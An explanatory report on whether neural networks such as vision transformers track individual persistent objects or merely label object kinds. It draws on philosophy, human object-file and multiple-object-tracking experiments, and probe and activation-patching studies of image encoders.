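# Whether neural networks track persistent objects or only assign labels

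## What it means to track an object rather than label it

A neural network is a program whose behaviour comes from numerical weights adjusted during training. It can recognise objects without keeping track of them. Suppose two identical mugs are side by side on a kitchen table, and the left one is yours. Somebody moves both while you look away, and when you look back, two mugs are again side by side. A camera on the shelf has filmed everything.

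A network that only assigns labels gets every frame of that film right. Its output, "a mug" or "two mugs", is the same before and after the move. But it can't identify which mug is yours, because nothing in the last frame distinguishes your mug from the other. To do that, a system has to start a record of your mug in the first frame and update it as the mug moves. If the camera had been off during the move, no system could identify your mug. A good tracker would then mark the mug as lost, which a labeller can't do because it keeps no record of individual mugs.

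A label is an output, or a feature inside the network, that identifies the kind of thing present but not which one it is. Individuation means treating something as one object distinct from others, including others that look the same. Tracking means keeping one record attached to one object while its position, appearance or visibility changes (psychologists call such a record in people an object file). Binding means joining the features or facts that belong to one object and keeping them apart from those of others, so that "yours" applies to the left mug and not the right one. A system can have some of these abilities without the rest. For example, it might separate the two mugs in a single photograph by their positions but lose track of both in the next.

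### Where the contrast comes from

In *Individuals* (1959), the Oxford philosopher P. F. Strawson discussed what he called feature-placing sentences, such as "It is raining", where "it" does not refer to an object. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Peter Frederick Strawson* explains that such a sentence affirms the presence of a feature and does not designate an object and describe it. Xiaoqiang Han gives "there is snow there" as another example, and describes the feature as typically "a general kind of stuff". "Mug here" can be read the same way, and an image classifier's output need not mean more than that.

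Strawson also argued that even a better description can't guarantee that a thinker picks out exactly one object, because any description might fit two things. A longer label ("white mug, small chip, blue rim") makes a duplicate less likely but doesn't rule one out. To pick out exactly one object, a thinker ultimately has to relate it in space and time to what they perceive now. And since people move about, they have to re-identify objects and places they met earlier.

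In *Word and Object* (1960), the American logician W. V. Quine approached this distinction through language learning. A child can learn "water" by learning how much of what is around it counts as water, but to learn "apple" it must also learn how much counts as *an* apple and how much as another. Quine called this divided reference. He pointed out that it is hard to tell whether a child has learned it, because a child who responds to a heap with "apples" may only have learned a word for apple stuff in heaps. Quine thought the difference shows in the use of phrases like "same apple", "another apple" and "not that apple".

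That warning applies fairly well to networks. A network could get "two mugs" from the amount of mug-coloured surface in the picture, so a correct count is weak evidence that it represents two separate mugs. The questions that matter are the kind Quine asked, such as whether this is the same mug as that one or a different one.

### What happens inside a transformer

Answering those questions for a network requires looking inside it. Most of the networks in the later tests are transformers, the architecture behind current AI assistants and many vision models. A transformer processes its input as tokens. In text, a token is a word or a piece of one. In an image, it is a patch, one square of a fixed grid. A mug may cover a dozen patches, so no single patch corresponds to the whole mug.

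For each token the network holds a vector, a list of numbers (768 of them in one common vision model). These numbers are its activations. They pass through a stack of layers, and each layer adds something to them. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of such models, write the step from one layer to the next as

$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

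Here $h_\ell$ is the set of vectors after layer $\ell$, Attn is the attention module, and MLP is a small network that transforms each token's vector separately. The formula omits a rescaling step. The running total $h$ is called the residual stream. Whatever an early layer adds to it stays available to later layers unless one of them cancels it, so the residual stream is the natural place to look for any record of your mug that a transformer has while processing an image.

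Since the MLP handles each token alone, only attention moves information between tokens. From each token's vector, attention computes a query, a key and a value. The weight that token $t$ places on token $t'$ depends on how well the query of one matches the key of the other:

$$A_{t,t'} = \mathrm{softmax}_{t'}\!\left(\frac{q_t \cdot k_{t'}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)$$

The softmax turns the match scores into positive shares that add up to one, and token $t$ receives the values of the other tokens in those proportions. Here $d$ is the length of the query and key vectors. If the query from a patch of a mug's handle matched the keys from its own mug but not those from an identical mug beside it, information would pool within one mug. Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025) reason in *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?* that if a vision transformer groups patches into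 objects, the grouping has to show up in such relations between pairs of tokens.

### Reading information out with probes

A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a property from a network's activations. The researcher runs the network on many images, stores the activation vectors, and trains the probe on them while the network's weights stay fixed. The simplest kind, a linear probe, takes a weighted sum of the numbers in one vector and compares it with a cut-off. This may be enough to tell whether an image patch is part of a mug.

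Sameness is a property of pairs, which makes it hard for a linear probe to detect. Li and colleagues tried a probe that adds the scores of two patches, $\sigma(Wx + Wy + b)$, where $x$ and $y$ are the patches' vectors, $W$ and $b$ are learned, and $\sigma$ converts the sum into a probability. Suppose every patch of the left mug scores $a$ and every patch of the right mug scores $c$. Two left patches give $2a$, two right patches give $2c$, and one of each gives $a + c$, which is exactly halfway between, so no cut-off can separate the mixed pair from both matched pairs.

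Multiplying the scores removes the problem. With $a = 1$ and $c = -1$, both kinds of matched pair give $1$ and the mixed pair gives $-1$. The pairwise probe that Li and colleagues call quadratic, $\sigma(x^\top W_1^\top W_2\, y + b)$, does this multiplication over many dimensions and has the same form as the query–key product in attention.

They also built a probe that first assigns each patch to a class of object and then compares the classes. By design, this probe cannot tell two identical mugs apart, because it labels every patch of both as "mug". It therefore serves as a baseline for what labels alone can achieve. A pairwise probe has to beat this baseline, preferably on objects of the same kind, before anyone should claim that a network individuates objects.

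### Why a probe shows presence and an intervention shows use

High probe accuracy can mislead, in part because the probe may have learned the task by itself, with little help from the network. To check for this in language models, Hewitt and Liang (2019) gave each word type a random label and trained the same sort of probe on those labels. A probe that does well on this random task is memorising. Similar accuracies on the real and random tasks can still hide a difference in what the activations carry. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) cites a case from Voita and Titov (2020) in which accuracy at one layer was 97.5 on the real task and 91.9 on the random one, but transmitting the labels with the activations to hand took 85 kilobits for the real task and 470 for the random one. Fewer bits are needed when the activations make the labels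 easy to predict, so the activations did carry the real property in a readily usable form.

The other way a probe can mislead is more serious for judging a model. The probe can find information in the activations that has no effect on the output, because the researcher trained the probe and the network has no access to it. Elazar and colleagues (2021) removed the information that a probe relied on and measured how the model's behaviour changed. According to *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026), they found that a probe's performance need not correlate with how much the property matters to the task.

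An intervention directly tests whether a network uses a piece of information. The researcher changes or swaps activations during a run and checks whether the output changes as a hypothesis predicts. The usual version, activation patching, takes two runs, one on a source input and one on a target input. At a chosen layer, the researcher replaces part of the target's activations with the corresponding part from the source, then lets the run continue. If the output shifts towards the source's answer, the copied activations influence that answer.

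Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, used both methods on one vision transformer and got very different results. They trained it to count black squares and rectangles, from one to ten, until it counted correctly on every held-out image. Then they took an image with two objects, A and B, made a copy without B, and swapped activations between the model's runs on the two images.

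In the early layers, as expected, transplanting object B's activations into the one-object run changed the count from one to two. In the middle layers, transplanting object A's activations also changed the count from one to two, even though A is in both images. Yet probes at that depth could recover the count only weakly from object patches. In the last layers, the probes recovered the count from those same patches with over 90% accuracy, but transplanting the patches' activations had no effect.

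The network also has a summary token, an extra position from which it produces its answer. Probes could decode the count from this token with over 90% accuracy by the middle layers, but swapping the token's value changed the output only in the last layers. Huang and Chang tentatively suggest that the swapped value does not last because attention keeps adding to the token in between.

This evidence comes from one small network on artificial pictures, and the transplants were imperfect. With four objects, transplanting the rectangle and any two of the three squares never restored a count of four. Still, the mismatch held over 20 image pairs and in both directions, so someone relying on probes alone would have picked the wrong patches at the wrong depth.

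Interventions can also mislead. Barez and colleagues note that a transformer may hold the same information in several places, so changing one copy can fail to change the output even though the network uses that information. A swap may also disturb several features at once and produce the expected output in an unintended way. A convincing test therefore needs controls. For the mugs, one would take a run in which yours ends up on the left and a run in which it ends up on the right, and swap only the suspected record between them. The output should switch from "the left one is yours" to "the right one is yours", but the network should still report two objects and label both as mugs.

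### The case against neural networks, as of 2021

The tests examine a doubt raised in strong terms by Benjamin Peters and Nikolaus Kriegeskorte, who study human vision and its computer models. In *What is a perceptual object?* (2019), they observed that networks matched people at labelling objects in images but remained largely "tethered to the sensory input". They went further in *Capturing the objects of vision with neural networks* (2021), which discusses feedforward networks. In these networks, signals pass once from input to output with no loops. Peters and Kriegeskorte wrote that the networks' representations "lack any concept of an object" and that the networks "represent things as stuff". By "stuff" they meant summary statistics of texture, material and perhaps category, as opposed to "things", the objects that a brain picks out individually.

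Peters and Kriegeskorte gave two reasons for concluding that the standard vision networks of the time did not track objects, and these reasons deserve different weight. The first is architectural. The networks analysed each video frame separately, so they could not use past observations to interpret the present one, and no amount of training would change that. The second concerns what training had produced. Recognition networks relied on texture more than people do and did not decompose a scene into objects, but a network trained differently could behave otherwise. Peters and Kriegeskorte did not think tracking was impossible for neural networks in general. They pointed to computer-vision systems that already localised and followed multiple objects, and they recommended recurrent networks, which carry a state forward in time.

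Greff, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020) argued in *On the Binding Problem in Artificial Neural Networks* that existing networks could not flexibly combine information spread across the network, because training fixes the weights and the weights largely determine where information flows. They divided the problem into forming separate entities from raw input (segregation), keeping them separate in the activations (representation), and using them to build new inferences (composition). They cited two symptoms: image classifiers were less affected than people by scrambled pictures that kept their local texture, and networks had difficulty learning to tell whether two shapes were the same.

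Their best-known illustration is the superposition catastrophe, a problem that goes back to the early 1960s. Suppose a network has one unit each for red, green, apple and pear. A red apple is $(1,0,1,0)$ and a green pear is $(0,1,0,1)$. If both are shown at once and their activations add, the result is $(1,1,1,1)$. A green apple and a red pear give the same vector, so every label is correct but the information about which colour goes with which fruit is lost. In the mug example, "mug, left, yours" plus "mug, right, not yours" gives the same total as "mug, left, not yours" plus "mug, right, yours".

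Both papers describe an earlier generation of networks. Peters and Kriegeskorte wrote that the best models for object recognition were convolutional networks, which slide fixed filters over an image. A transformer keeps a separate vector for each patch and computes new attention weights for each input, so the flow of information depends on what is in the picture. This answers the simplest form of the binding complaint, but Greff and colleagues, who knew about attention and granted that it had brought encouraging results in certain domains, still judged the general problem unresolved. Attention makes it possible for a network to represent two mugs separately, but testing is needed to find out whether training leads it to do so.

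Whether a network tracks objects or only labels them also affects whether its goals can be about a particular real object. A household robot might have the goal of cleaning your mug. If its network represents the mug only as "white mug", washing a different white mug would satisfy the goal as the robot represents it, because nothing in the network picks out yours.

This report begins with experiments on human vision because they give the clearest standard for what tracking requires. It then covers tests on networks, from least to most demanding: separating two objects of the same kind in an image and tying facts to the right entity in a text, updating those facts when something changes, following one of several identical objects as they move, and keeping track of an object that has gone out of sight. Models with tracking built in provide a comparison. After this evidence, it becomes worth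 asking whether an internal record refers to anything outside the model, and whether a goal can inherit that reference.

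## What experiments on human vision say tracking requires

People who watch two identical mugs change places can usually tell afterwards which one is theirs. Psychologists have studied what vision must do to make this possible for more than forty years. They mostly use simple displays of letters, crosses and discs, in which knowing what kind of object is present doesn't help. The experiments test separately the abilities that ordinary vision uses together, and researchers can run versions of most of them on a neural network.

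### Joining the features of one object

People sometimes see the right features but assign some of them to the wrong object, the mistake that Greff and colleagues feared in networks. Treisman and Gelade (1980) proposed that vision registers simple features such as colour and orientation separately, across the whole scene at once. In their account, joining these features into objects requires attention, which goes to one place at a time. If that is right, people attending to something else should sometimes join features wrongly.

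In 1982, Anne Treisman and Hilary Schmidt briefly flashed a row of coloured letters with a black digit at each end, and asked participants to report the digits first and then any letters they had seen. After a display with a red X and a green T, for example, a participant might report a green X. Treisman called these errors illusory conjunctions. Random guessing can't explain them, because participants made them more often than they reported a colour or letter that was not in the display.

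Treisman's theory also explained symptoms of Balint's syndrome, which follows damage to both parietal lobes, according to the Society for Neuroscience's *Anne Treisman*. Friedman-Hill, Robertson and Treisman (1995) described one such patient, R.M., who mixed up the colours and shapes of objects even when he could look at them freely. He also couldn't judge where things were, which suggests that people use location to work out which features go together.

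### Object files and the reviewing experiment

Tracking requires more than joining features correctly at one moment. Daniel Kahneman, Treisman and Brian Gibbs (1992) proposed that when an object appears, the visual system opens a temporary record for it, called an object file, and updates the contents as the object moves or changes. In their example, onlookers in the Superman stories call out that it's a bird, then a plane, then Superman. The onlookers change the label, but "it" refers to the same object throughout. On this theory, a label is one entry in an object file, and the file can persist when the label changes.

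The experiment they used to look for such files has three steps:

1. Two shapes, such as a triangle and a square, appear on a screen with a different letter in each.
2. The letters disappear and the empty shapes move to new positions.
3. A single letter appears in one of the shapes, and the participant names it as fast as possible.

The final letter may be the one that was in the same shape before, the one that was in the other shape, or a new one. People name a letter faster if they have just seen it anywhere on the screen, so the measurement that matters is a difference between two response times:

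$$\text{object-specific benefit} = RT_{\text{other shape}} - RT_{\text{same shape}}$$

In both cases the participant has just seen the letter, so any general benefit from seeing it cancels out, and the remaining difference in speed depends on which object carried the letter. Kahneman, Treisman and Gibbs found that people responded faster when the letter returned in the same shape, and they designed the displays so that the letter's location couldn't explain this. A system that stored only a list of recently seen letters would respond equally fast in both cases.

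They explained the result with three operations. Correspondence determines whether each object now in view is new or was somewhere else a moment ago. Reviewing retrieves what the object's file holds from the earlier view. Impletion combines the old and new information into the experience of a single object that has moved or changed. In the letter experiment, the square's movement establishes that it is the same square, reviewing retrieves its earlier letter, and people name the new letter faster if the two match. The other two operations depend on correspondence, because if it selects the wrong file, reviewing retrieves another object's features.

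Later researchers found the same benefit with photographs of unfamiliar faces, so a file can store how one particular thing looked, not just a category the viewer already knew.

The contents of an object file can differ from what a person reports. *The relationship between object files and conscious perception* describes an experiment in which two identical objects approached each other and could have either streamed past or bounced off each other. When the display strongly favoured streaming, observers reported it on over 95% of trials, yet the benefit followed the paths the objects would have taken had they bounced. A network's answer to "is this the same one?" may likewise be a poor guide to the records inside it, which is one more reason to test those records directly.

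### Following several identical objects at once

Zenon Pylyshyn, a cognitive scientist, thought that vision must pick out an object before it can describe it. Judging that one dot is above another, for instance, requires having singled out both dots. He proposed a small set of visual indexes, which he called FINSTs, for "fingers of instantiation". A finger resting on a moving object stays in contact with it and gives you a way to find out more about it, even if you don't know its colour or kind. An index does the same for vision, and an object file can then store what vision learns about the indexed object. (Whether such a link is enough for the file to refer to the object is a philosophical question for later.)

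Pylyshyn and Storm (1988), in *Tracking multiple independent targets*, tested whether people can maintain several of these contacts at once. They showed seven students ten identical white crosses and flashed one to five of them to mark them as targets. The flashing stopped and all ten crosses moved for 7 to 15 seconds, changing speed and direction at random every few hundred milliseconds. At some point, one cross briefly turned into a solid square, and the students had to press a key only if that cross was a target. They had to keep their eyes on the centre of the screen, and a trial ended if their gaze strayed by more than two degrees.

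Overall, the students missed 9.3% of the target flashes and wrongly responded to another cross on 4.9% of trials. With five targets they got 85.6% right, though individual error rates ranged from 6% to 28%. Once the flashing stopped, all the crosses looked the same, so only a cross's history made it a target. A system that judged each frame by itself would press the key as often for non-targets as for targets.

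A viewer could do this task without following several objects at once. They could attend to the targets one at a time, remember each one's location, and later return to each location and take the nearest object to be the target. This works when objects are slow and far apart, but when they are fast and crowded, the nearest object is often the wrong one.

Pylyshyn and Storm's second experiment was designed so that attending to the objects one at a time would fail. Eleven students followed four targets among eight objects, which moved at about 7.6 degrees of visual angle per second on average, with another object always within 1.5 degrees of each target. The researchers then simulated the one-at-a-time strategy on the same animations. At the fastest speed of attention then reported, it would get less than 8% of trials right, or less than 20% if it also predicted where each target was heading.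 Even allowing for lucky guesses, it would not exceed about 40%. The students correctly identified 87% of the target flashes.

This is strong evidence against the one-at-a-time strategy, at least in the forms Pylyshyn and Storm simulated, but weaker evidence for a fixed set of indexes. In the first experiment, errors and response times rose with the number of targets. They acknowledged that a purely parallel process wouldn't produce this pattern unless the targets shared some limited resource.

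### Keeping the targets but losing which is which

If each index stays on one object, a person who has followed four targets should know which is which. Pylyshyn (2004), in *Some puzzling findings in multiple object tracking*, tested this by giving each target an identity, such as a name or a starting corner of the screen. Participants could pick out the targets at the end, but they were poor at saying which was which.

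One plausible cause is that records get exchanged when objects come close together. An exchange between a target and a non-target leads the participant to make an error, but the standard task can't detect an exchange between two targets, because both records are still on targets and the participant's score doesn't drop.

Horowitz, Klieger and colleagues (2007), in *Tracking Unique Objects*, found a similar gap with objects that looked different from one another. People followed cartoon animals that ended up hidden behind cartoon cacti. They did much worse when asked for one particular animal ("Where is the zebra?") than when asked where all the targets were, although they could locate some individual animals. A slow shell game is hard too. Pailian and colleagues (2020) hid coloured balls of wool under shells and swapped two shells at a time, once a second. After four swaps, adults were right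 about 95% of the time with two shells but only 80% with three.

These results have led some researchers to doubt that people need indexes at all. *Multiple Object Tracking Without Pre-attentive Indexing* (Ayare and Srivastava, 2024) offers an account without them. In principle, a system could keep a single set of target positions and repeatedly move each position to the nearest object. It could then tell targets from non-targets fairly well without any record of which target was which, but tracking requires more than that. A network could do well on the standard task and still be unable to answer the mug question ("which one is mine?"), which is like the zebra question.

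### What infants expect of objects

Infants can't describe what they see, so researchers measure how long they look. Infants tend to look longer at an event that conflicts with what they expect, which lets researchers test whether infants represent an object before they have a word for it.

Elizabeth Spelke, a developmental psychologist, argued that young infants expect objects to hold together as they move (cohesion) and to travel along unbroken paths (continuity). Kellman and Spelke (1983) showed four-month-olds a rod moving back and forth behind a block that hid its middle. When the block was taken away, the infants looked longer at two short rods than at one long one, as if they had taken the moving ends to be parts of one object. Spelke and colleagues (1995) tested continuity with two screens separated by a gap. An object went behind one screen, and a matching object came out from behind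 the other without anything crossing the gap. Infants who had seen this then looked longer at one object than at two, which suggests they had inferred that there were two.

Baillargeon, Spelke and Wasserman (1985) studied what five-month-olds expect of an object they can't see. The infants watched a screen swing back through half a circle, like a drawbridge, until they lost interest. The researchers then placed a box in its path. The rising screen hid the box, then either stopped where the box should have blocked it or swung through the full half circle. The infants looked longer at the full swing, even though they had just seen that movement many times. Rivera, Wakeley and Langer (1999) objected that infants may prefer to watch more movement. The same objection would apply to a network whose "surprise" rises with the amount of motion in a video, so any such test needs a version in which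 the same motion is physically possible.

Fei Xu and Susan Carey (1996) asked what infants use to work out how many objects there are. A toy such as a duck came out from one side of a screen and went back, then a different toy, such as a ball, did the same on the other side. When the screen dropped, it revealed either one toy or two. Adults infer that there are two, because a duck can't become a ball. Ten-month-olds did not look longer at the single toy than their usual preferences would predict. But if they had first seen both toys at once, one on each side of the screen, they did look longer when only one remained. Ten-month-olds can tell a duck from a ball, but they don't seem to use kind to count objects. Twelve-month-olds succeeded with kind alone.

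*Infants' Understanding of Object-Directed Action* distinguishes knowing that "there are two things" from knowing that "there is a yellow ball and a pink bear", and describes how infants have difficulty keeping features attached to an object once it is out of sight. An infant can apparently keep a record of a hidden object that includes very few of its features. A network that labels every frame accurately but keeps no record of any individual object has almost the opposite limitation.

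### Whether the number of files is fixed

For years, studies of tracking repeatedly found a limit of about four objects. A natural explanation was that vision has about four indexes or files, leaving none for a fifth object. Alvarez and Franconeri (2007), in *How many objects can you track*, tested this against the alternative that objects share a resource, so tracking more of them leaves less for each.

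In one experiment, people watched sixteen identical circles, with between one and eight marked as targets, and adjusted the speed to the fastest at which they could follow every target. Their top speed fell with each added target, including by 30% from one target to two. If people had four independent trackers, their top speed should have stayed the same for one to four targets and dropped after that. People could follow up to eight slow objects, but only one at high enough speeds. In a separate check at the speeds each person had set, people were about 94% accurate regardless of the number of targets.

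The top speed fell in a nearly straight line against the logarithm of the number of targets, reaching zero at about eight. If $v(n)$ is the top speed for $n$ targets, that implies roughly

$$v(n) \approx v(1)\left(1 - \frac{\ln n}{\ln 8}\right)$$

For two targets this gives a drop of a third, close to the 30% they measured, and there is no special break at four.

More moving objects also means more near misses, so the decline might come from interference between objects. Holcombe and Chen (2011), in *Tracking a single fast-moving object exhausts attentional resources*, kept the objects far apart to rule this out. The top speed for two targets was still much lower than for one, and about what they would expect if people could follow only one target at high speed. Neither interference nor a fixed number of trackers predicts this result.

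Tracking seems to have a separate limit in each half of the visual field. *Attending to Moving Objects* (Holcombe, 2023) attributes each limit to processes in one hemisphere of the brain. A person who has reached the limit on the left can add targets on the right with little effect on tracking those on the left. Holcombe also concludes that people have a higher capacity for selecting and updating positions than for colours and shapes.

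On balance, the evidence suggests that people track objects with a shared resource rather than a fixed set of object files. Errors beyond four objects are therefore not a sign that a network tracks objects as humans do. A network with a fixed number of slots, an engineered counterpart of object files, is based on a theory of human vision whose simplest form does not fit the evidence well.

### What decides that two views show the same object

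The traditional view of correspondence is that people match an object now in view to one seen earlier by relying first on position and movement. In the tunnel effect, which Burke studied in 1952, an object goes behind a screen and another comes out when and where the first was due. People see a single object pass behind the screen even if a yellow ball went in and a red cup came out, and even though they know that balls do not become cups.

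Hollingworth and Franconeri (2009) found that when objects briefly went behind something, people used surface features such as colour, as well as path, to match them when they reappeared. This challenged the view that people rely on path alone when the interruption lasts a second or less. Nobody disputes that appearance matters over long delays. For example, you recognise your dog in the evening as the one you left in the morning because of how it looks.

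Eye movements provide another test, because each jump of the eyes shifts the image of every object on the retina. *The role of color in transsaccadic object correspondence* reports that colour helps to establish that an object is the same one across such jumps, and that a drastic change in a feature central to an object's identity can break continuity. But in the experiments in *Object files across eye movements*, people were still faster to look back at an object they had looked at before, even when its colour had changed. The paper concludes that correspondence can survive a change in an object's features because the visual system can update them.

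These findings are compatible if matching features are evidence that an object is the same one, but not a requirement. When the path is clear, an object can change colour and people will still treat it as the same object. When a jump or a screen leaves a gap in the path, appearance helps people decide which candidate is the original object. Different features may also play different roles. Caulfield, Halberda and Green (2026), in *Probing the language of perception*, report that object files distinguish between the features that make an object pop out and its other features. Wilcox (1999) found that infants use shape and size to tell objects apart by about four and a half months, but colour only by about eleven and a half months.

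A network can therefore use appearance and still track objects, but we should doubt that it does if it uses only appearance. Researchers can test whether it relies only on appearance by using scenes in which matching objects by appearance gives a different answer from matching them by path.

### Six criteria for a network

The human experiments suggest six things to ask of a network, each with a failure to expect if the network only assigns labels.

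| Criterion | Example of a test | Expected failure of a network that only assigns labels |
|---|---|---|
| It groups features by object | Show a red triangle with a green circle, then a green triangle with a red circle | It gives the same answer for both pictures, or pairs colours with shapes at random |
| It separates look-alikes | Put two identical mugs side by side and ask which image patches belong to the same mug | It treats all the mug patches as belonging together |
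| Its record survives a change of appearance | Let a target change colour as it moves while another object takes on the old colour | It follows the old colour to the wrong object |
| Its record survives occlusion | Send two identical objects behind separate screens and ask where the target is | It has no answer while they are hidden, and guesses when they come out |
| It updates the record | Move a key from one of two identical boxes to the other, then ask what each holds | It reports that there is a key but can't keep straight which box has it now |
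| It uses the record in behaviour | Swap the suspected records of two objects during a run | Its choice of object doesn't switch, because no such record controls it |

A network could pass some of these tests by using a detailed description instead of a record, so a test of tracking should use identical objects. The objects should also change places, so that position in a single frame doesn't reveal the answer, and the network should see enough of their paths to determine which is which.

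People lose targets too, so errors alone don't show that a network is a labeller. The pattern of errors is more informative. A tracker should do worse as objects become faster, closer together or more numerous, and should tend to confuse objects that have passed near each other. A labeller should do no better than chance at identifying which object is which, even with two slow, identical objects that never come close. Testers should therefore start with easy displays and add difficulty gradually, because either a tracker or a labeller could fail on a crowded display.

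The test question also affects what a network must track. A network that keeps only an unordered set of positions can report which objects were targets, but not which target started in the top left corner.

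## Testing whether a vision model separates two objects of the same kind

An image encoder is a network that turns a picture into vectors, one for each patch. If the picture contains two identical mugs, an encoder that separates them must encode whether two patches belong to the same mug. A still picture is the easiest test of individuation because nothing moves, so the encoder needs no memory, and position alone is enough to tell the mugs apart.

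### Training a probe for "same object"

Later studies have built on the procedure that Li and colleagues used:

1. Take photographs in which people have outlined every object. Li and colleagues used a collection called ADE20K.
2. Run each photograph through the encoder and store every patch's vector at every layer. Their photographs had 1,369 patches each.
3. Sample pairs of patches and use the outlines to mark each pair "same object" or "different objects".
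4. At each layer, train a pairwise probe to predict the mark.
5. Train a second probe that knows only each patch's class, and compare the two.

Their best pairwise probe was the quadratic one, which multiplies the two patches' scores. Written out as a sum, it is

$$P(\text{same}) = \sigma\!\left(\sum_{i=1}^{k} s_i\,(w_i \cdot x)(w_i \cdot y) + b\right)$$

Each $w_i$ is a learned set of weights that gives each patch a score. The sign $s_i$ is plus or minus one and determines whether two scores of the same sign count for or against "same object". The number of scores per patch, $k$, is much smaller than the length of the vectors.

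The best layer of each encoder gave these accuracies:

| Encoder | How it was trained | Accuracy on "same object" |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-Large | Matching different views of one picture, without labels | 90.2% |
| Supervised transformer | Predicting class labels | 84.2% |
| CLIP | Matching pictures to captions | 82.9% |
| MAE | Filling in hidden patches | 76.3% |
| No encoder | Always answering "different" | 72.6% |

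Always answering "different" does well because most pairs of patches come from different objects. DINOv2-Large makes about 64% fewer errors than this baseline, and MAE makes about 14% fewer. Li and colleagues also tried a single cut-off on the distance between the two patches' vectors, with no other training, and it was 77.16% accurate. MAE's result is therefore weak evidence of anything beyond similarity.

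From the middle layers of DINOv2-Large onwards, the quadratic probe also beat the class-only probe. Li and colleagues concluded that the encoder represents something finer than class. They then made a picture of two identical red cars, a red car of another brand and a red boat. In the middle layers, the probe increasingly grouped each patch with the rest of its own car. In later layers it began to group the cars together, and by the last layer it classified many pairs of patches from the two identical cars as belonging to the same object.

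Li and colleagues suggest that the encoder loses the distinction between identical cars because it discards position. A transformer adds a position code to each patch at the start, and they prove that two identical patches with the same code would get identical outputs from attention. Only the code can therefore separate matching patches of identical cars. At about layer 21 of 24, probes became noticeably worse at recovering a patch's position. A tester who looks only at the last layer could wrongly conclude that the encoder never separated the cars.

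### Whether the encoder uses this information

Li and colleagues next took the component of each patch's vector that the probe uses at layer 18 and shuffled these components among the patches of the image. They then retrained a simple classifier to outline objects from the altered vectors and measured how well its outlines overlapped with the correct ones.

Shuffling the component reduced overlap from 44.1% to 39.2%, a loss of about a ninth, when the task was to mark regions by class. The loss was about a fifth, from 35.1% to 28.2%, when each object needed its own outline. We should expect a larger loss on the second task if the component carries information about which object a patch belongs to. Blending in the correct signal raised overlap on individual objects to 37.0%.

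These results are stronger evidence about what the component contains than about whether the encoder uses it, because the researchers trained the classifier that drew the outlines. DINOv2's own training loss, which rose from 0.618 to 0.675 after the shuffle, is more relevant to whether the encoder uses the component. But shuffling any informative component would probably raise the loss, so a stronger test would compare this increase with the effect of shuffling a random component of the same size. Attention weights correlated only modestly with the probe's scores (0.16 and 0.20 in two middle layers). Li and colleagues acknowledge that they have not established a causal link between binding and performance on later tasks.

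### What the probe's score measures

Two patches of one object are usually close together, so a probe could score well just by linking neighbours. Suppose two touching mugs, each four patches wide, fill a row of eight patches. There are 12 pairs of patches within a mug and 16 pairs across the two. The rule "same object if no more than two patches apart" correctly classifies 10 of the pairs within a mug and 13 of the pairs across the two, so it is 82% accurate without representing either mug. Beating the class-only probe doesn't rule this out, because an encoder could do that by combining class with nearness.

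Singal (2026), in *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon*, measured how the probe's answer depends on distance. Among pairs that really do come from one object, the probability that the probe links them falls with their distance $d$, counted in patches:

$$P(\text{same} \mid d) = a\,e^{-d/\lambda} + c$$

The first term is a local effect, which shrinks to about 37% of its starting value over a distance $\lambda$. The second is a constant floor. For DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2, on the COCO photograph collection, $\lambda$ was about 5.5 patches and $c$ about 0.43. The measured probability fell from 0.69 for the closest pairs to 0.44 for pairs more than 15 patches apart. On average, then, the probe rated the far ends of a large object as slightly more likely to be two objects than one.

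The curves for small and large objects were nearly the same, which suggests that distance matters more than size. The decline also appeared with three types of probe, though its steepness varied. CLIP had a similar curve, while MAE had almost no same-object signal. Singal regards the local term as unsurprising, since neighbouring patches tend to have similar features, and attributes the floor, which this similarity does not explain, to class.

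Singal tested the probe on pairs of patches from two different objects. The probe should answer "different" for every pair, but it did so less often when the objects belonged to the same class. The gap was 13.5 percentage points in DINOv2 and 12.5 in DINOv3. Matching the pairs for distance left a gap of 12.6 points, and matching them for object size left 13.1. A classifier using only the similarity of the two vectors had gaps of 4.8 and 6.0 points, so feature similarity explains less than half of the gap.

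A model that only assigned labels would link a patch of the left mug to a patch of the right mug every time. An encoder that individuated objects perfectly would separate two mugs as reliably as a mug and a spoon, leaving no gap. The gap of 12 or 13 points is much smaller than a pure labeller's would be, so these encoders do carry information about individual objects, but they still partly confuse objects of the same class. The confusion was worse for small objects on COCO, where the gap reached 27.8 points.

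This study has a single author, who probed four layers in each of two models and checked CLIP and MAE with one layer and one probe. The headline gap for DINOv2 comes from the worst of its four layers. The gap was 6.8 points at the depth where Li and colleagues got 90.2%, and 4.0 points at the last layer. This narrowing is hard to reconcile with their car picture, in which the identical cars merged towards the last layer. Exact duplicates may behave differently from the varied chairs and people in ordinary photographs, but neither study tests this. The dependence on distance seems well supported, since it held on two datasets. The claim that class confusion is about twice what similarity explains is less well supported outside the worst layers.

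### Two identical shapes, and how the encoder groups them

A cleaner test uses objects that are exact copies. In *I Walk the Line*, Tartaglini and Lepori (2026) made pictures containing two identical blobs, 5 to 12 pixels apart, and trained the same kind of probe to predict whether two patches came from the same blob. The probe can't use class, colour or shape to tell the blobs apart, and always giving the more common answer would be right only 50.1% of the time. Across seven encoders, the probe's accuracy at the best layer ranged from 90.4% to 99.0%.

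MAE scored highest, although it was barely above the baseline in Li and colleagues' test. The MAE models differed in size, but the pictures differed more, with two plain shapes on a plain background here and a cluttered room in Li and colleagues' test. MAE evidently keeps enough information to separate identical objects in an easy scene, so a poor result on photographs doesn't prove that an encoder can't individuate objects at all.

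Gestalt psychologists proposed that people treat pieces forming a continuous line as parts of one thing. To test whether the encoders group patches this way, Tartaglini and Lepori rotated each patch of a blob, or shuffled its patches within the area it covered, which broke the outline but kept the blob's contents and overall position. Accuracy fell by 6 to 12 points, so continuity helps. But accuracy stayed above 81% for every encoder, so most of the performance must come from cues such as nearness and similarity.

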